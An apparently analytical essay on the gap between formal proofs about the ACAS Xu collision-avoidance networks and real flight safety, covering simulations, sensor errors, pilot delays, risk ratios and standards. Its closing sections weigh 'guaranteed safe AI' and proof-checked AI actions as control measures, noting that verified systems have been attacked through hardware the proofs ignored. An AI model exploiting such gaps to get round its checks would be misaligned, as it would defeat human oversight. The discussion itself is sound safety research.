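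Against an intruder without an avoidance system, the risk ratio was 0.030 for TCAS II and 0.014 for ACAS Xa. Vertical-rate changes of up to 500 feet per minute added no risk for TCAS II, but larger ones did. ACAS Xa handled such changes better. With responsive coordination, in which the unmanned aircraft avoided climbing or descending towards the other, the risk stayed below those two baselines in every case. Londner assumed that the unmanned aircraft had perfect sensors, so the result shows the benefit of the rule, not of real equipment.

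The case also violates Bak and Tran's assumption that τ counts down steadily, because τ can jump when an aircraft changes its climb rate. Coordination itself is easier to include. If a message from the intruder rules out right turns, the software has to choose from the remaining advisories. A verifier can prove a property separately for three cases, with left turns, right turns or neither ruled out.

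Several intruders are harder to handle than one. Two equipped intruders could send conflicting restrictions, for instance if one above the ownship rules out a climb and one below rules out a descent. The simulations by Londner and by Stroeve and colleagues, like the closed-loop proofs, include only pairs of aircraft. An encounter model of pairs cannot be used to estimate how often such conflicts occur, because it gives no probability that a third aircraft is nearby.

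### Near the ground

The surrounding software withholds some advisories near the ground. TCAS II issues no orders below about 1,000 feet above the ground, and it does not order descents until slightly higher. ACAS Xu uses online costs to block descents at low altitude, and the sensitivity of its logic also changes with altitude.

The prototype networks have no input for height above the ground. A proof that a network never scores "clear of conflict" (COC) best therefore does not show that an aircraft on its final approach will receive an order to maneuver. A ban on descents does not affect the turns the networks advise, but it removes one of the full system's options for avoiding a collision.

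Withholding orders also has drawbacks. Pilots who tested the helicopter version, ACAS Xr, in a simulator found traffic alerts alone insufficient near airports, according to NASA slides. They also found that orders to level off did not create enough separation during hovering and approach. Reliable Robotics, which is developing an autonomous Cessna Caravan, has tested the transition between en-route airspace and airspace near airports in staged encounters at Hollister Municipal Airport in California. AIN's *Reliable Completes Detect-and-avoid Tests Near Airports* (2026) reports that ACAS X behaves differently in the two. A proof therefore has to state which kind of airspace it covers.

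### Simulating sensor errors and pilots together

An agent-based simulation gives each sensor, aircraft and pilot its own model, with its own random errors, and simulates their interactions second by second. Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* applies this method to four sets of 50,000 encounters between manned aircraft. Differences in how pilots respond affected the number of NMACs much more than the choice between TCAS II and ACAS Xa. Sensor errors usually had the least effect.

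One ACAS Xa encounter shows why delayed pilot responses make safety harder to prove. When both pilots responded as the standard expects, the aircraft passed 659 feet apart vertically. When one pilot ignored every advisory, they passed 450 feet apart. When that pilot responded slowly, there was an NMAC, because the pilot had just begun to level off when the advisory changed to descend, while the other aircraft had started to climb. Since a slow response can be worse than none, checking only the fastest response and no response does not prove that the responses in between are safe.

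Sensor errors can have a similar effect. In encounters where at least one run ended in an NMAC, the vertical distances with ACAS Xa clustered below 200 feet and around 1,300 feet, with few in between, because a small error changed the sequence of orders and therefore the outcome. The usual shortcut, which simulates a flight without errors and then adds an altimeter error to the final distance, misses this effect. When Stroeve instead simulated the altimeter errors during the flight, the estimated probability of an NMAC in encounters with turns rose by 63% for ACAS Xa and by 5.6% for TCAS II. He suggests that designers may have tuned ACAS Xa too closely to the shortcut, though he has not tested this.

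Stroeve and colleagues simulated ACAS Xu, using the standard's tables, in 36 encounters between two slow unmanned aircraft on a collision course. When the pilots ignored the "remain well clear" guidance and followed only orders to turn, no run without sensor errors came closer than 2.5 times the NMAC limits. They also ran each encounter ten times with sensor errors, and at least one of these 360 runs ended in an NMAC. When the pilots followed both the guidance and the orders to turn, no run came closer than 2.8 times the limits. The sample is small and the encounters are simple, but the simulated system is much closer to real equipment than the prototype networks are.

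The "remain well clear" function had a different problem. ACAS Xu does not coordinate this guidance between aircraft, and the guidance takes no account of where either aircraft is going. The simulated pilots turned away, turned back as soon as the guidance allowed, and had to turn away again. In one encounter the aircraft were still doing this when the simulation ended, five minutes after they should have passed each other. With sensor errors, the aircraft escaped this pattern in three of ten runs. Real controllers and pilots would probably intervene, but an autopilot that strictly followed the guidance would not.

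In *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems* (2026), Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues showed nine professional remote pilots videos of ACAS Xu's guidance and of an alternative that uses both aircraft's planned routes. Eight preferred the alternative and one had no preference. The pilots only watched videos, and the researchers' institute wrote the software for the alternative, so this is weak evidence about performance in flight.

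### Flight tests

Flight tests use real radios, sensors and aircraft. *ACAS-Xu Initial Self-Separation Flight Tests* (Marston) reports that NASA flew ACAS Xu's early "remain well clear" function at Edwards Air Force Base in November and December 2014. A second ACAS Xu series followed in the summer of 2017. NASA (2018) partly credits this experience for a June 2018 flight in which its Ikhana aircraft entered shared airspace without a chase plane. *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr* (Rorie and Smith, 2024) describes the October 2023 tests of the helicopter version, which flew on a modified Sikorsky S-76B with a crew on board.

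These tests can reveal faults in the equipment and check the models used in simulation, which was one purpose of the ACAS Xu flights according to Aviation Today (2017). They cannot measure a small risk, because showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one encounter in 100 goes wrong would take about 300 independent encounters without a failure. Test pilots also fly scripted encounters with safety margins, so the sample does not represent ordinary traffic.

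### Which assumptions a proof could use

A closed-loop proof can include a delay if somebody can guarantee a maximum. The verifier then lets the aircraft start its turn at any moment up to that maximum and shows that every resulting path is safe. Clavière and colleagues used a simpler model with a fixed delay of one second. A proof can also include errors in position if they have a guaranteed maximum. Many of the quantities in this section have no guaranteed maximum, only a measured distribution.

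| Quantity | Possible assumption in a proof | Measured or modelled frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Link and display delay | At most 2.5 seconds, while the equipment works | – |
| Automatic response | A fixed maximum delay | – |
| Remote pilot's delay | None without excluding slow responses | 97% of first responses within 5 seconds |
| Following updated headings | None | Under 50% from the fourth update |
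| Altitude error | None without excluding large errors | Standard deviation of 76 feet for two aircraft together |
| Coordination | One proof for each set of permitted advisories | – |
| Withholding near the ground | An exact rule, apart from the error in measured height | – |

Stroeve models the altitude error as a normal distribution, which has no maximum. An engineer could set the error limit at three standard deviations, or 228 feet, which about one encounter in 370 would exceed. The vertical limit in a proof would then grow from 100 to 328 feet. In the earlier example of a climb at 1,500 feet per minute, the order would need 14.7 seconds to work instead of 5.6. A higher error limit excludes fewer encounters but requires earlier alerts, which means more alerts overall.

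The proof then gives a bound on the probability of an NMAC:

P(NMAC) ≤ P(at least one assumption fails)

If pilots miss the 5-second deadline in 3% of encounters and the altitude error exceeds its limit in 0.3%, the bound is 3.3%. It holds even if slow responses and large errors tend to occur together. But in the invented example used to explain importance sampling, only 0.2% of encounters would end in an NMAC without any system, so a bound of 3.3% is too weak to show that the system helps.

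An automatic response would remove the largest term, but pilots in NASA's trial rated the idea 2.5 out of 5 on average, and most wanted to keep the final decision. As long as a pilot must click "Send", cases outside the proof will be more common than the collisions the proof is meant to rule out. Only simulation or flight experience can show how many of those cases lead to a collision.

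## Simulation as evidence in the ACAS Xu standards

When a pilot responds late or an altitude error exceeds its limit, the encounter falls outside a proof's assumptions, although most such encounters still end safely. Engineers can simulate these encounters too and count the NMACs. The developers of ACAS Xu supported the 2020 standard with such simulations, not with proofs. The simulations estimate how often NMACs happen across many encounters, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on how realistic the simulated traffic, sensors and pilots are.

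### What the standard prescribes

RTCA published the ACAS Xu standard as DO-386, and EUROCAE published it as ED-275. Volume I sets the minimum performance of the equipment and describes tests on the bench and on the aircraft. Volume II contains the algorithms. Manufacturers must also follow aviation's general standards for software (DO-178C) and electronic hardware (DO-254).

The standard applies only to en route airspace. By default, ACAS Xu issues no orders below 1,000 feet, and it does not implement RTCA's requirements for flight near airports. ACAS Xu may issue an order based on an intruder's broadcast position only after confirming it by radar or by interrogating the transponder. This check guards against false broadcasts, but the standard does not cover other kinds of cyberattack.

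The standard also leaves out the pilot's display. Display requirements are in DO-365, RTCA's standard for complete detect-and-avoid systems. Tests of the ACAS Xu equipment alone would therefore not have revealed the display error in NASA's pilot trial.

DO-365 sets performance requirements without prescribing an algorithm. It divides detect-and-avoid systems into classes. Class 1 only suggests manoeuvres, Class 2 adds TCAS II, and Class 3 is ACAS Xu. RTCA published DO-365 in 2017. DO-365B, a major revision completed in 2021, added ground radar and flight near airports. A catalogue of standards still lists the December 2020 edition of ED-275 as current.

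*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) compares DO-386 with HorizontalCAS, a research system that Julian and Kochenderfer proved safe in some encounters. DO-386 has a surveillance range of up to 14 nautical miles (about 85,000 feet) for head-on intruders, while HorizontalCAS covers 56,000 feet and the prototype ACAS Xu networks cover 60,760 feet. Equipment built to the standard may therefore have been tracking an intruder for some time before it enters the range that a proof about either set of networks can cover.

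### Matching the algorithm and validating it

A product that reproduces the test suite's expected results very probably implements the published algorithm correctly. Passing therefore supports the part of premise 3 that concerns programming. It does not show that the algorithm is safe, because a product that correctly implements a faulty algorithm also passes.

A product can also fail the comparison without being less safe. Julian and colleagues' single large network disagreed with the table at 2.02% of grid points. If the same rate applied in flight and the disagreements were independent, the network would match the table throughout a one-minute encounter only about 29% of the time. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly, but it would be hard for a network to reproduce results computed from a table, even if the network caused fewer NMACs.

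Evidence about the algorithm itself comes from validation. EUROCAE reports that ACAS Xu went through the same process as TCAS II and ACAS Xa: hazard analysis, stress testing, safety validation and operational validation. In hazard analysis, engineers work out what can fail and the consequences. In stress testing, they look for encounters in which the system fails. *Adaptive Stress Testing* automates this search with reinforcement learning, a form of learning by trial and error. Safety validation estimates the probability of an NMAC, and operational validation covers, for example, how often the system alerts or reverses an order. The introduction to the standard gives no numerical results for these steps.

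Some results are available for a development version of ACAS Xa. *Adaptive Stress Testing* compares it with TCAS II on several encounter sets, including these two:

| Encounter set | Encounters | NMACs per 10,000 with TCAS II | NMACs per 10,000 with ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 5,956,128 | 2.179 | 1.744 |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 410.6 | 187.3 |

ACAS Xa had a fifth fewer NMACs than TCAS II on LLCEM and less than half as many on SA01. The choice of encounters affects the rate far more than the choice of system does, since the rate for TCAS II is almost 190 times higher on SA01 than on LLCEM. An NMAC probability is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the encounters used to estimate it. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* explains that developers use many encounter sets because each can expose different weaknesses.

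### A simulation study for the FAA

The FAA sets minimum standards for aircraft equipment in Technical Standard Orders. To support the order on detect-and-avoid systems, Serres, Gill and colleagues simulated systems that only just meet the requirements of DO-365B (*RTCA Detect and Avoid Phase 2*, 2022). They modelled normal operation, and MITRE was to combine their results with a separate analysis of equipment failures.

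The study leaves simulating ACAS Xu to future work because the system would first have to be built into the simulator. The simulated aircraft used DAIDALUS, a NASA program that suggests manoeuvres, and in some scenarios TCAS II as well. The study therefore provides no risk ratio for ACAS Xu, but it shows in detail how engineers produce such a figure and what can change it.

Serres and colleagues ran 66 main scenarios with at least one million encounters each. Every encounter involved one unmanned aircraft and one intruder without a collision avoidance system. For each of three types of unmanned aircraft, they generated correlated encounters, uncorrelated encounters and encounters near airports. They used importance sampling for the first two kinds to include more dangerous cases. They set target distributions for speed, climb rate and altitude, but the correlated model did not produce enough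 encounters to meet all these targets, so they filled about 40% of each correlated set at random.

In each simulated second, a sensor model adds errors to the intruder's true position, a tracking program estimates its state, and DAIDALUS suggests a manoeuvre. A simulated pilot then chooses a manoeuvre. For the most urgent alerts in en route airspace, the pilot takes an average of 5 seconds to decide and 3 more to act. For other alerts, consulting a controller can add 11 seconds on average. The simulated pilot sometimes turns less than DAIDALUS suggests, or in the opposite direction, because pilots did so in experiments. The equipment and radio link add a total delay of 4 to 6 seconds.

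The table shows approximate results for aircraft using ground radar together with signals from the intruder:

| Unmanned aircraft | Top speed | Climb rate | Risk ratio en route | Risk ratio near airports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High altitude, long endurance | 291 knots | 2,500 ft/min | 0.1 | Usually below 0.1 |
| Medium altitude, long endurance | 200 knots | 1,500 ft/min | 0.2 | Usually below 0.1 |
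| Low-end performance | 110 knots | 500 ft/min | Nearly 0.4 | Below 0.25 |

With the same logic and the same type of sensors, the en route risk ratio was about four times higher for the least agile aircraft than for the most agile. Adding TCAS II reduced the risk for the two faster types but increased it for the slowest. This may be because TCAS II tells aircraft to climb or descend, and the slowest type climbs at only 500 feet per minute. That type could not carry ACAS Xu, which requires a climb rate of 1,000 feet per minute.

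Changes in the assumptions also had large effects. Near airports, raising the equipment delay from 4 to 5 seconds increased the risk ratio by about 60%. When Serres and colleagues tripled or quadrupled the vertical errors of the ground radar in correlated encounters, the risk ratio rose above 1, meaning flying with the system was more dangerous than without it.

Adding intruders' broadcast positions to the radar and transponder data increased the risk when intruders reported their altitude in steps of 100 feet. The tracking program's estimate of vertical speed jumped as it switched between sources, and the guidance depended on that estimate. Serres and colleagues warn that many configurations may miss the required risk ratios even with the most accurate sensors, and they suspect the tracking program is the cause.

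Each ratio has a 95% confidence interval, calculated by drawing encounters at random from the simulated ones 100 times and recomputing the ratio each time. The interval reflects only chance variation, not errors in the encounter model, the pilot model or the software. An earlier study of the medium-altitude aircraft estimated that the system reduced losses of the "well clear" distance to about 30% of the number without it, while the new baseline put this figure at about 50%. With a million encounters, chance is unlikely to explain such a difference, and Serres and colleagues suggest that changes to DAIDALUS and the encounters may be responsible.

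### Simulated NMAC rates of the table and the networks

Julian and colleagues used simulation to test whether compressing the ACAS Xu table had made it less safe. In 1.5 million encounters with sensor noise, the probability of an NMAC was 1.546 in 10,000 with the table and 1.272 in 10,000 with the single large network. If every encounter counted equally, that would be about 232 and 191 NMACs.

Chance makes the difference between two counts of rare, independent events vary by roughly the square root of their sum. That square root is 21 here. The observed difference of 41 is about twice that, so it only just reaches the usual threshold for calling a result unlikely to be chance.

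The researchers then changed the table to reduce split advisories. They compared the updated table with three successive sets of 45 small networks in 10 million encounters:

| Logic | NMACs per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a reversal | Encounters with a split advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 1.472 | 67.1% | 2.7% | 9.7% |
| First set of networks | 1.846 | 56.7% | 4.8% | 7.0% |
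| COC penalty moved to the surrounding code | 1.564 | 61.0% | 4.4% | 7.5% |
| Training adjusted for online costs | 1.451 | 65.1% | 3.1% | 8.0% |

The first set was clearly worse than the table. It would have had about 1,846 NMACs, compared with 1,472 for the table, and chance would typically produce a difference of only about 58. It also alerted in a million fewer encounters, which may partly explain the extra NMACs. Simulation revealed this problem, and the researchers improved the training data in response.

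The final set of networks would have had about 1,451 NMACs, 21 fewer than the table. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 54. Julian and colleagues write that the final networks outperform the table on every measure except reversals, but the data don't establish this for NMACs, where the networks' true rate could be anywhere from about 8% lower than the table's to 6% higher. If the small advantage is real, detecting it this way would take roughly 250 million encounters.

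This calculation treats the two simulations as independent, although both systems probably flew the same encounters. If they did, the comparison depends only on the encounters where exactly one system had an NMAC. A difference of 21 would be convincing if there were fewer than about 115 such encounters, which would mean that the systems shared some 1,400 NMACs. This seems unlikely, because the networks alerted in about 190,000 fewer encounters than the table did. Julian and colleagues give only the totals, so readers cannot check this from the paper.

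They also do not state whether they weighted the encounters. If they used importance sampling, the actual number of simulated NMACs could be much larger than 1,451, and a few NMACs with large weights could dominate the estimate, so the margin of error could be smaller or larger than calculated here.

Common events are much easier to measure. The final networks reversed an order in about 314,000 encounters, and the table did so in about 270,000. This 16% increase, which Julian and colleagues call slight, is far too large to be due to chance. The simulations therefore measure precisely how often the networks reverse an order, but they don't settle whether the networks are safer than the table.

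The NMAC rate can be above zero even if a simulation produces no NMACs. If each encounter ends in an NMAC with probability p, the probability of seeing none in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. So 10 million encounters without an NMAC would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 3 in 10 million for encounters drawn in the same way.

### Average risk and worst cases

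Bak and Tran tested whether random simulation would have found the collisions that their backward search found in the ACAS Xu networks. They simulated encounters in batches of 1.5 million, as many as Julian and colleagues used in their first test, but without sensor noise. Each encounter began with the aircraft between 60,760 and 63,160 feet apart. They drew the angles and speeds uniformly from the networks' full range, so unusual speeds were as likely as ordinary ones.

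They repeated this 100 times for aircraft at the same altitude and 100 times for aircraft whose altitudes were converging. At the same altitude, the batches of 1.5 million encounters averaged 17.07 NMACs each. With converging altitudes, the average was 0.07, or about seven NMACs in 150 million encounters. At that rate, about 93% of batches would contain no NMAC.

An engineer who saw such an empty batch could correctly conclude with 95% confidence that the rate was below 2 in a million, since the actual rate was about 1 in 20 million. The engineer would be wrong to conclude that no collision is possible.

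The simulations also missed collisions across whole ranges of speeds. In the simulated NMACs, the fastest ownship flew at 452 feet per second when the aircraft were at the same altitude and at 343 when their altitudes were converging. The backward search found collisions with ownships at 882 and 964. For intruders in the simulated same-altitude NMACs, Bak and Tran report a lowest speed of 927.6 feet per second, an average of 997.8 and a standard deviation of 147.5. These three figures cannot all be right, because the intruder's speed never exceeded 1,200, which would limit the standard deviation to about 119. Even so, the slowest intruder in the collisions from their search flew at 390 feet per second, far below the reported average.

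The risk ratio in these simulations would still look excellent. Bak and Tran do not report how many NMACs would occur without the networks, but geometry gives an estimate. If both aircraft fly straight from random directions at a distance R, they pass within 500 feet of each other with probability

500 / (π × R)

which is about 0.26% at 62,000 feet. That is about 3,900 encounters in a batch of 1.5 million. Some would pass through the danger zone between the once-a-second checks, leaving perhaps 3,000. With the networks, there were 17. The risk ratio is therefore about 0.5% for aircraft at the same altitude, despite collisions such as the tail chase.

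### NMACs that the system causes

A risk ratio combines two kinds of NMAC. In an unresolved NMAC, the aircraft would have come too close without the system, and the system fails to prevent it. In an induced NMAC, the aircraft would have passed safely without the system. In this invented example, both systems face encounters that would produce 1,000 NMACs if nobody manoeuvred:

| | Unresolved NMACs | Induced NMACs | Risk ratio |
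|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 10 | 0.1 |
| System B | 20 | 80 | 0.1 |

System B prevents more of the original NMACs but endangers eight times as many aircraft that would otherwise have been safe. The risk ratio alone does not distinguish the two systems.

Serres and colleagues therefore report the two kinds separately. In their correlated baseline runs, most of the remaining risk came from induced NMACs. They suggest this is because controllers had usually already acted in the recorded encounters, so few of the aircraft were on a collision course and many were due to pass at a modest distance. In such traffic there are few NMACs to prevent and many opportunities for a manoeuvre to cause one. Induced NMACs made up a much smaller share in uncorrelated encounters.

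Bak and Tran make the same criticism of the risk ratio, citing the tail chase, in which the networks caused the collision. They also acknowledge the main argument for the ratio, that no system can be safe against a faster intruder that deliberately pursues the ownship. Engineers therefore need some measure of average risk.

This argument is sound, but it does not apply to the collisions Bak and Tran found, because their intruders only flew straight. A more reasonable requirement than perfect safety would be that the system never causes an NMAC with an intruder that flies straight. A backward search could test this requirement, but a low risk ratio could not show that a system meets it.

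### From a risk ratio to collisions per flight hour

Even a reliable risk ratio does not give the probability of a collision. Premise 7 concerns the other quantities needed:

collisions per flight hour = encounters per flight hour × P(NMAC without the system) × risk ratio × P(collision | NMAC)

The NMAC probability here is per encounter. If a looser definition of an encounter doubled the number of encounters without adding any NMACs, this probability would halve, and its product with the encounter rate would stay the same. An analyst must therefore use the same definition for both factors. Serres and colleagues did not convert their results into rates, and explain that doing so would require an agreed definition of an encounter and a known encounter rate.

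The last factor depends on the size of the aircraft. They estimate that a collision occurs when the horizontal distance is less than half the sum of the two wingspans and the vertical distance is less than half the sum of the two heights. Suppose that two jets each have a wingspan of 100 feet and a height of 35 feet, and that any miss distance within the NMAC limits is equally likely. Then

P(collision | NMAC) = (100 / 500) × (35 / 100) = 7%

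This is probably too high, because a wing is much thinner than the aircraft is tall. For two light aircraft with wingspans of 36 feet and heights of 9 feet, the result is about 0.6%.

Published figures for manned aircraft give rough values for the other factors:

| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters per flight hour | 0.02 | American radar recordings from 2007–2008, all regions and altitudes |
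| P(NMAC without the system) | 0.17% | The NMAC rate with TCAS II on the LLCEM set, divided by the risk ratio below |
| Risk ratio | 0.125 | Simulation estimates that TCAS II cuts the risk about eightfold if one aircraft carries it |
| P(collision given an NMAC) | 7% | Geometry of two jets, as above |

The eightfold reduction comes from *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. Multiplying the four factors gives about one collision per 3 million flight hours. The same survey gives the actual rate for jet transport aircraft as about one per 650 million flight hours, so the estimate is about 200 times too high.

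There are several likely reasons. The encounter rate includes small aircraft at low altitude, whereas airliners spend most of their time at high altitude under air traffic control. In many pairs of airliners, both aircraft carry TCAS II and coordinate their manoeuvres, which reduces the risk further. Pilots may also see each other in time. Even if each factor is roughly right, their product does not describe any one group of aircraft, because the factors were measured for different groups.

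The problem is worse for unmanned aircraft because nobody has measured an encounter rate for large ones flying routinely among other traffic, though encounter models can supply simulated values. The simulations behind the standards estimate the risk ratio, and the other factors have to come from elsewhere.

The risk ratio also changes with the traffic. Suppose a system has a risk ratio of 0.1 against intruders with transponders and 0.4 against those without. If intruders without transponders account for 10% of the NMACs that would occur without the system, the overall ratio is 0.13. If their share rises to 50%, the overall ratio is 0.25, although the system has not changed. If the number of encounters also doubles and everything else stays the same, the number of NMACs with the system almost quadruples.

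### What service experience can show

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* reports that worldwide jet traffic has grown eightfold since 1970, to more than 75 million flight hours a year, while the rate of mid-air collisions has fallen by a factor of nearly 100. TCAS II probably contributed, but so did better radar, transponders, training and procedures. The collision record does not show how much each contributed.

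By the same figures, collisions are too rare to show whether ACAS Xa is safer than TCAS II. At one collision per 650 million flight hours, the world's jets have one about every nine years. To show with 95% confidence that the collision rate with a new system is no higher, a fleet using it would need to fly about 1.95 billion hours without a collision. The entire jet fleet would take 26 years to fly that many hours, and a tenth of the fleet would take 260.

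Monitoring therefore has to rely on more frequent events. EUROCONTROL found one TCAS II advisory per 7,250 flight hours in busy European airspace. If that rate applied to all jets, there would be about 10,000 advisories a year. Within months, analysts could learn how often a new system alerts, how often it reverses an order and whether pilots follow its orders. Such records can also reveal specific faults, as they did after the Überlingen collision.

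EUROCAE expects engineers to continue assessing ACAS Xu as such systems enter American airspace. A fleet of 100 unmanned aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would fly 365,000 hours a year and, at the European rate for TCAS II, receive about 50 advisories. That many would be enough to detect widespread problems with pilot response, but far too few to check a risk ratio.

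## What the gap implies for verifying more general learned systems

Researchers have been proving properties of the ACAS Xu networks since 2017, but nobody has shown that an aircraft steered by them would be safe in ordinary traffic. Some AI researchers nevertheless want proofs of safety for much more general systems. An argument from ACAS Xu suggests that they will find this harder:

1. ACAS Xu is a favourable case for proof. Its networks are small and take five numbers as input, the physics is known, everyone agrees on the event to avoid, and radars have recorded traffic for decades.
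2. Proofs about the networks still did not settle whether aircraft using them would be safe.
3. More general systems lack these advantages.
4. The gap between a proof and safety should therefore be larger for them.

### How favourable the case is

Engineers can also check the networks against the table, an advantage the list leaves out. But some of the listed advantages are weaker than they look. Physics describes how an aircraft turns but not when a pilot clicks "Send". The radar recordings contain almost no large unmanned aircraft. People agree that an NMAC is bad, but not on how many needless alerts to accept to prevent one.

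ACAS Xu is harder than many other systems in one respect. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air and wait, so no safe controller exists against a faster intruder that pursues the ownship. A DNA synthesiser can refuse an order, and a chatbot can decline to answer, usually with little harm. If doing nothing is harmless, a safe controller always exists, and the remaining question is how often it can do something useful.

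### Whether the prototype was to blame

The proofs may have settled so little because Katz and colleagues chose the ten properties to test a verification program, not to certify an aircraft, and because the networks were an early prototype. Better properties and better networks might have closed the gap.

This objection is partly right. Engineers can derive a requirement from the motion of aircraft instead of choosing it by hand, and Teuber and colleagues showed how searches over single runs of a network can support a conclusion about whole flights. Nobody has done this for the networks that issue turn commands, but the obstacles are technical. It therefore seems that more work could establish premise 4, that the proved property is the right one, and premise 5, that good single decisions add up to safe flight.

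Some of the trouble lay in the prototype, but some lay outside any network. A better network would not make a pilot respond sooner, widen the radar's field of view or stop an intruder from turning. Even a proof that a perfect network avoids every intruder that flies straight, as long as the pilot responds within 5 seconds, would not cover encounters with slower responses. In NASA's trial, 3% of first responses took longer than that.

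### Whether more general systems face a larger gap

Size is the most obvious difference. Dividing each of five inputs into 20 ranges gives 3.2 million boxes, which a program can examine one by one. For a small black-and-white image with 10,000 pixels, dividing the brightness of each pixel into just two ranges gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ boxes, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Verification programs don't have to examine every box separately, but somebody still has to define the inputs that a property covers. For ACAS Xu, the definition can be a simple range, such as "the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away", but there is no comparable formula for "the image shows an aircraft".

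*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) recommends specifying the whole system instead of the component, an approach it takes from Sanjit Seshia and colleagues. Engineers cannot define the correct reading of every camera image, but they can define a collision between a car and a pedestrian. Similarly, a closed-loop proof for ACAS Xu needs a definition of an NMAC but not of the correct advisory in each state. However, a proof about the whole car must cover everything that happens between the image and the collision, including how often the software overlooks a pedestrian.

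However, a learned system's size matters less when the proof is about its output. One of their examples is a large language model that translates a program from C into Rust. A proof that both programs give the same results for every permitted input would settle most of what the user wanted to know. Because the proof concerns the translated program, it doesn't matter that the language model is vastly larger than an ACAS Xu network. The proof may still be hard to find, because the two programs can have very different structures. Any mistake in the original also carries over to the translation.

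The gap depends on how much has to happen between a system's output and the harm, and on how well people can describe those events. A larger or more general system therefore does not always have a larger gap. After a program is translated, little remains except running it on a computer. An ACAS Xu advisory passes through a radio link, a pilot and an aircraft, and its effect depends on what the intruder does. The effect of a chatbot's medical advice depends on the patient's body and on whether the patient follows the advice.

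### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues include the translation example in a programme they call "guaranteed safe AI". The programme has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects the world, and the safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. This evidence must be quantitative, but it can be an upper bound on the probability of harm instead of a proof that harm is impossible. The specification should reflect how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation.

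The work on ACAS X already contains all three components, though rarely in their strongest form at the same time:

| Evidence | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property 3 (Katz and colleagues) | None | COC is not best in one small range of inputs | Proof for 42 networks |
| Backward search (Bak and Tran) | Both aircraft at constant speed, intruder flies straight | No NMAC at the one-second checks | Proof for fast ownships with rounded inputs |
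| Derived requirement (Teuber and colleagues) | Intruder flies level, pilot responds at once | No NMAC at any moment | Proof for two VerticalCAS networks |
| Simulation (developers of ACAS X) | Random encounters, sensor errors and pilot delays | Low rate of NMACs | Estimate from a sample |

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the approaches to each component by the safety they would provide if they worked. Verifiers range from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to check, and strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or higher. World models range from level 0, where the assumptions are hidden in the training data, to level 5, where no model is needed because the specification holds in every possible world. Specifications range from level 0 to level 7, which would encode everything humans want in all contexts.

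By these definitions, the proof of property 3 arguably has a verifier at level 9, apart from rounding errors, and a world model at level 5, since the property holds however other aircraft behave. But it holds in every possible world only because it concerns nothing outside the network. The specification, a hand-written formula for a limited property, is at level 3, and the proof guarantees that the networks advise a turn when it is too late to help. As Dalrymple and colleagues explain, a verifier without a world model can check how outputs relate to inputs but not how they relate to outcomes.

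Simulation is a weaker verifier than formal proof, but it uses a much richer world model. The definition of guaranteed safe AI also allows an estimated upper bound on the probability of harm, if the estimate converges as computing power grows. On that reading, the simulations behind the ACAS Xu standard come closer to the aim of guaranteed safe AI than the proofs about single networks do.

World models also have to represent their own uncertainty. Where nobody can assign probabilities, as with some human behaviour, the model can include a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier has to show that the specification holds for each one. Jeannin and colleagues treated pilots this way.

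Where probabilities are available, they can enter the guarantee directly. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 1 in 1,000, the lower limit on the probability of avoiding harm is 94% for the sixty decisions in a one-minute encounter, but only about 0.005% for a system that takes 10,000 steps. Keeping it at 99% over 10,000 steps would require an ε of about one in a million. The actual probability may be higher, because an error in the model does not always lead to harm. Even so, a proof that is useful for a short encounter may guarantee little for a system that runs for weeks.

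### Proofs that accompany each action

*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the stronger claim that proof is the only way to guarantee safe control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Even an AI system that nobody understands could be required to supply a safety proof with each action it recommends. A separate program would check the proof, and the action would go ahead only if the proof was correct.

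Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code, so nobody would have to understand the AI system or even the proof. Tegmark adds that however intelligent a system becomes, it cannot prove a mathematical falsehood. The ModelPlex formula in the work on VerticalCAS could serve as a similar check in flight.

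The checker confirms only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover. Following Tegmark and Omohundro, they propose building larger systems from simple parts, such as sensors and memory chips, each with a proof about its physical behaviour and a way to reveal tampering.

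### Objections to the programme

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe AGI is feasible and notes that a proof could lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. ACAS Xu gives little support to this worry, since none of its known problems came from an error in the laws of motion. Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that current physics is reliable under ordinary conditions, and that a specification can require the system to stay within them.

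Missing facts are a more serious problem. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even perfect knowledge of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on details of human cells that have to be observed. One of their examples is a system that screens DNA orders and rejects any sequence that could be used to harm people. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, partly because the function of much of human RNA is unknown.

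Engineers could prove a narrower requirement, that a DNA synthesiser rejects every sequence on a fixed list of known pathogens, because the software only has to compare strings of letters. But a customer could alter a listed sequence slightly, or order it in pieces from several companies. The proof would still be valid without preventing the harm, much as a network can satisfy property 3 and still turn too late.

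A proof must also describe the system that people use. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that rival companies or countries could check each other's proofs with minimal trust. Anyone could check the proof, but they would also need evidence that the deployed system is the one it describes. Even the small ACAS Xu networks exist in two versions with different input scales, and a person using a chatbot over the internet cannot see which model is answering.

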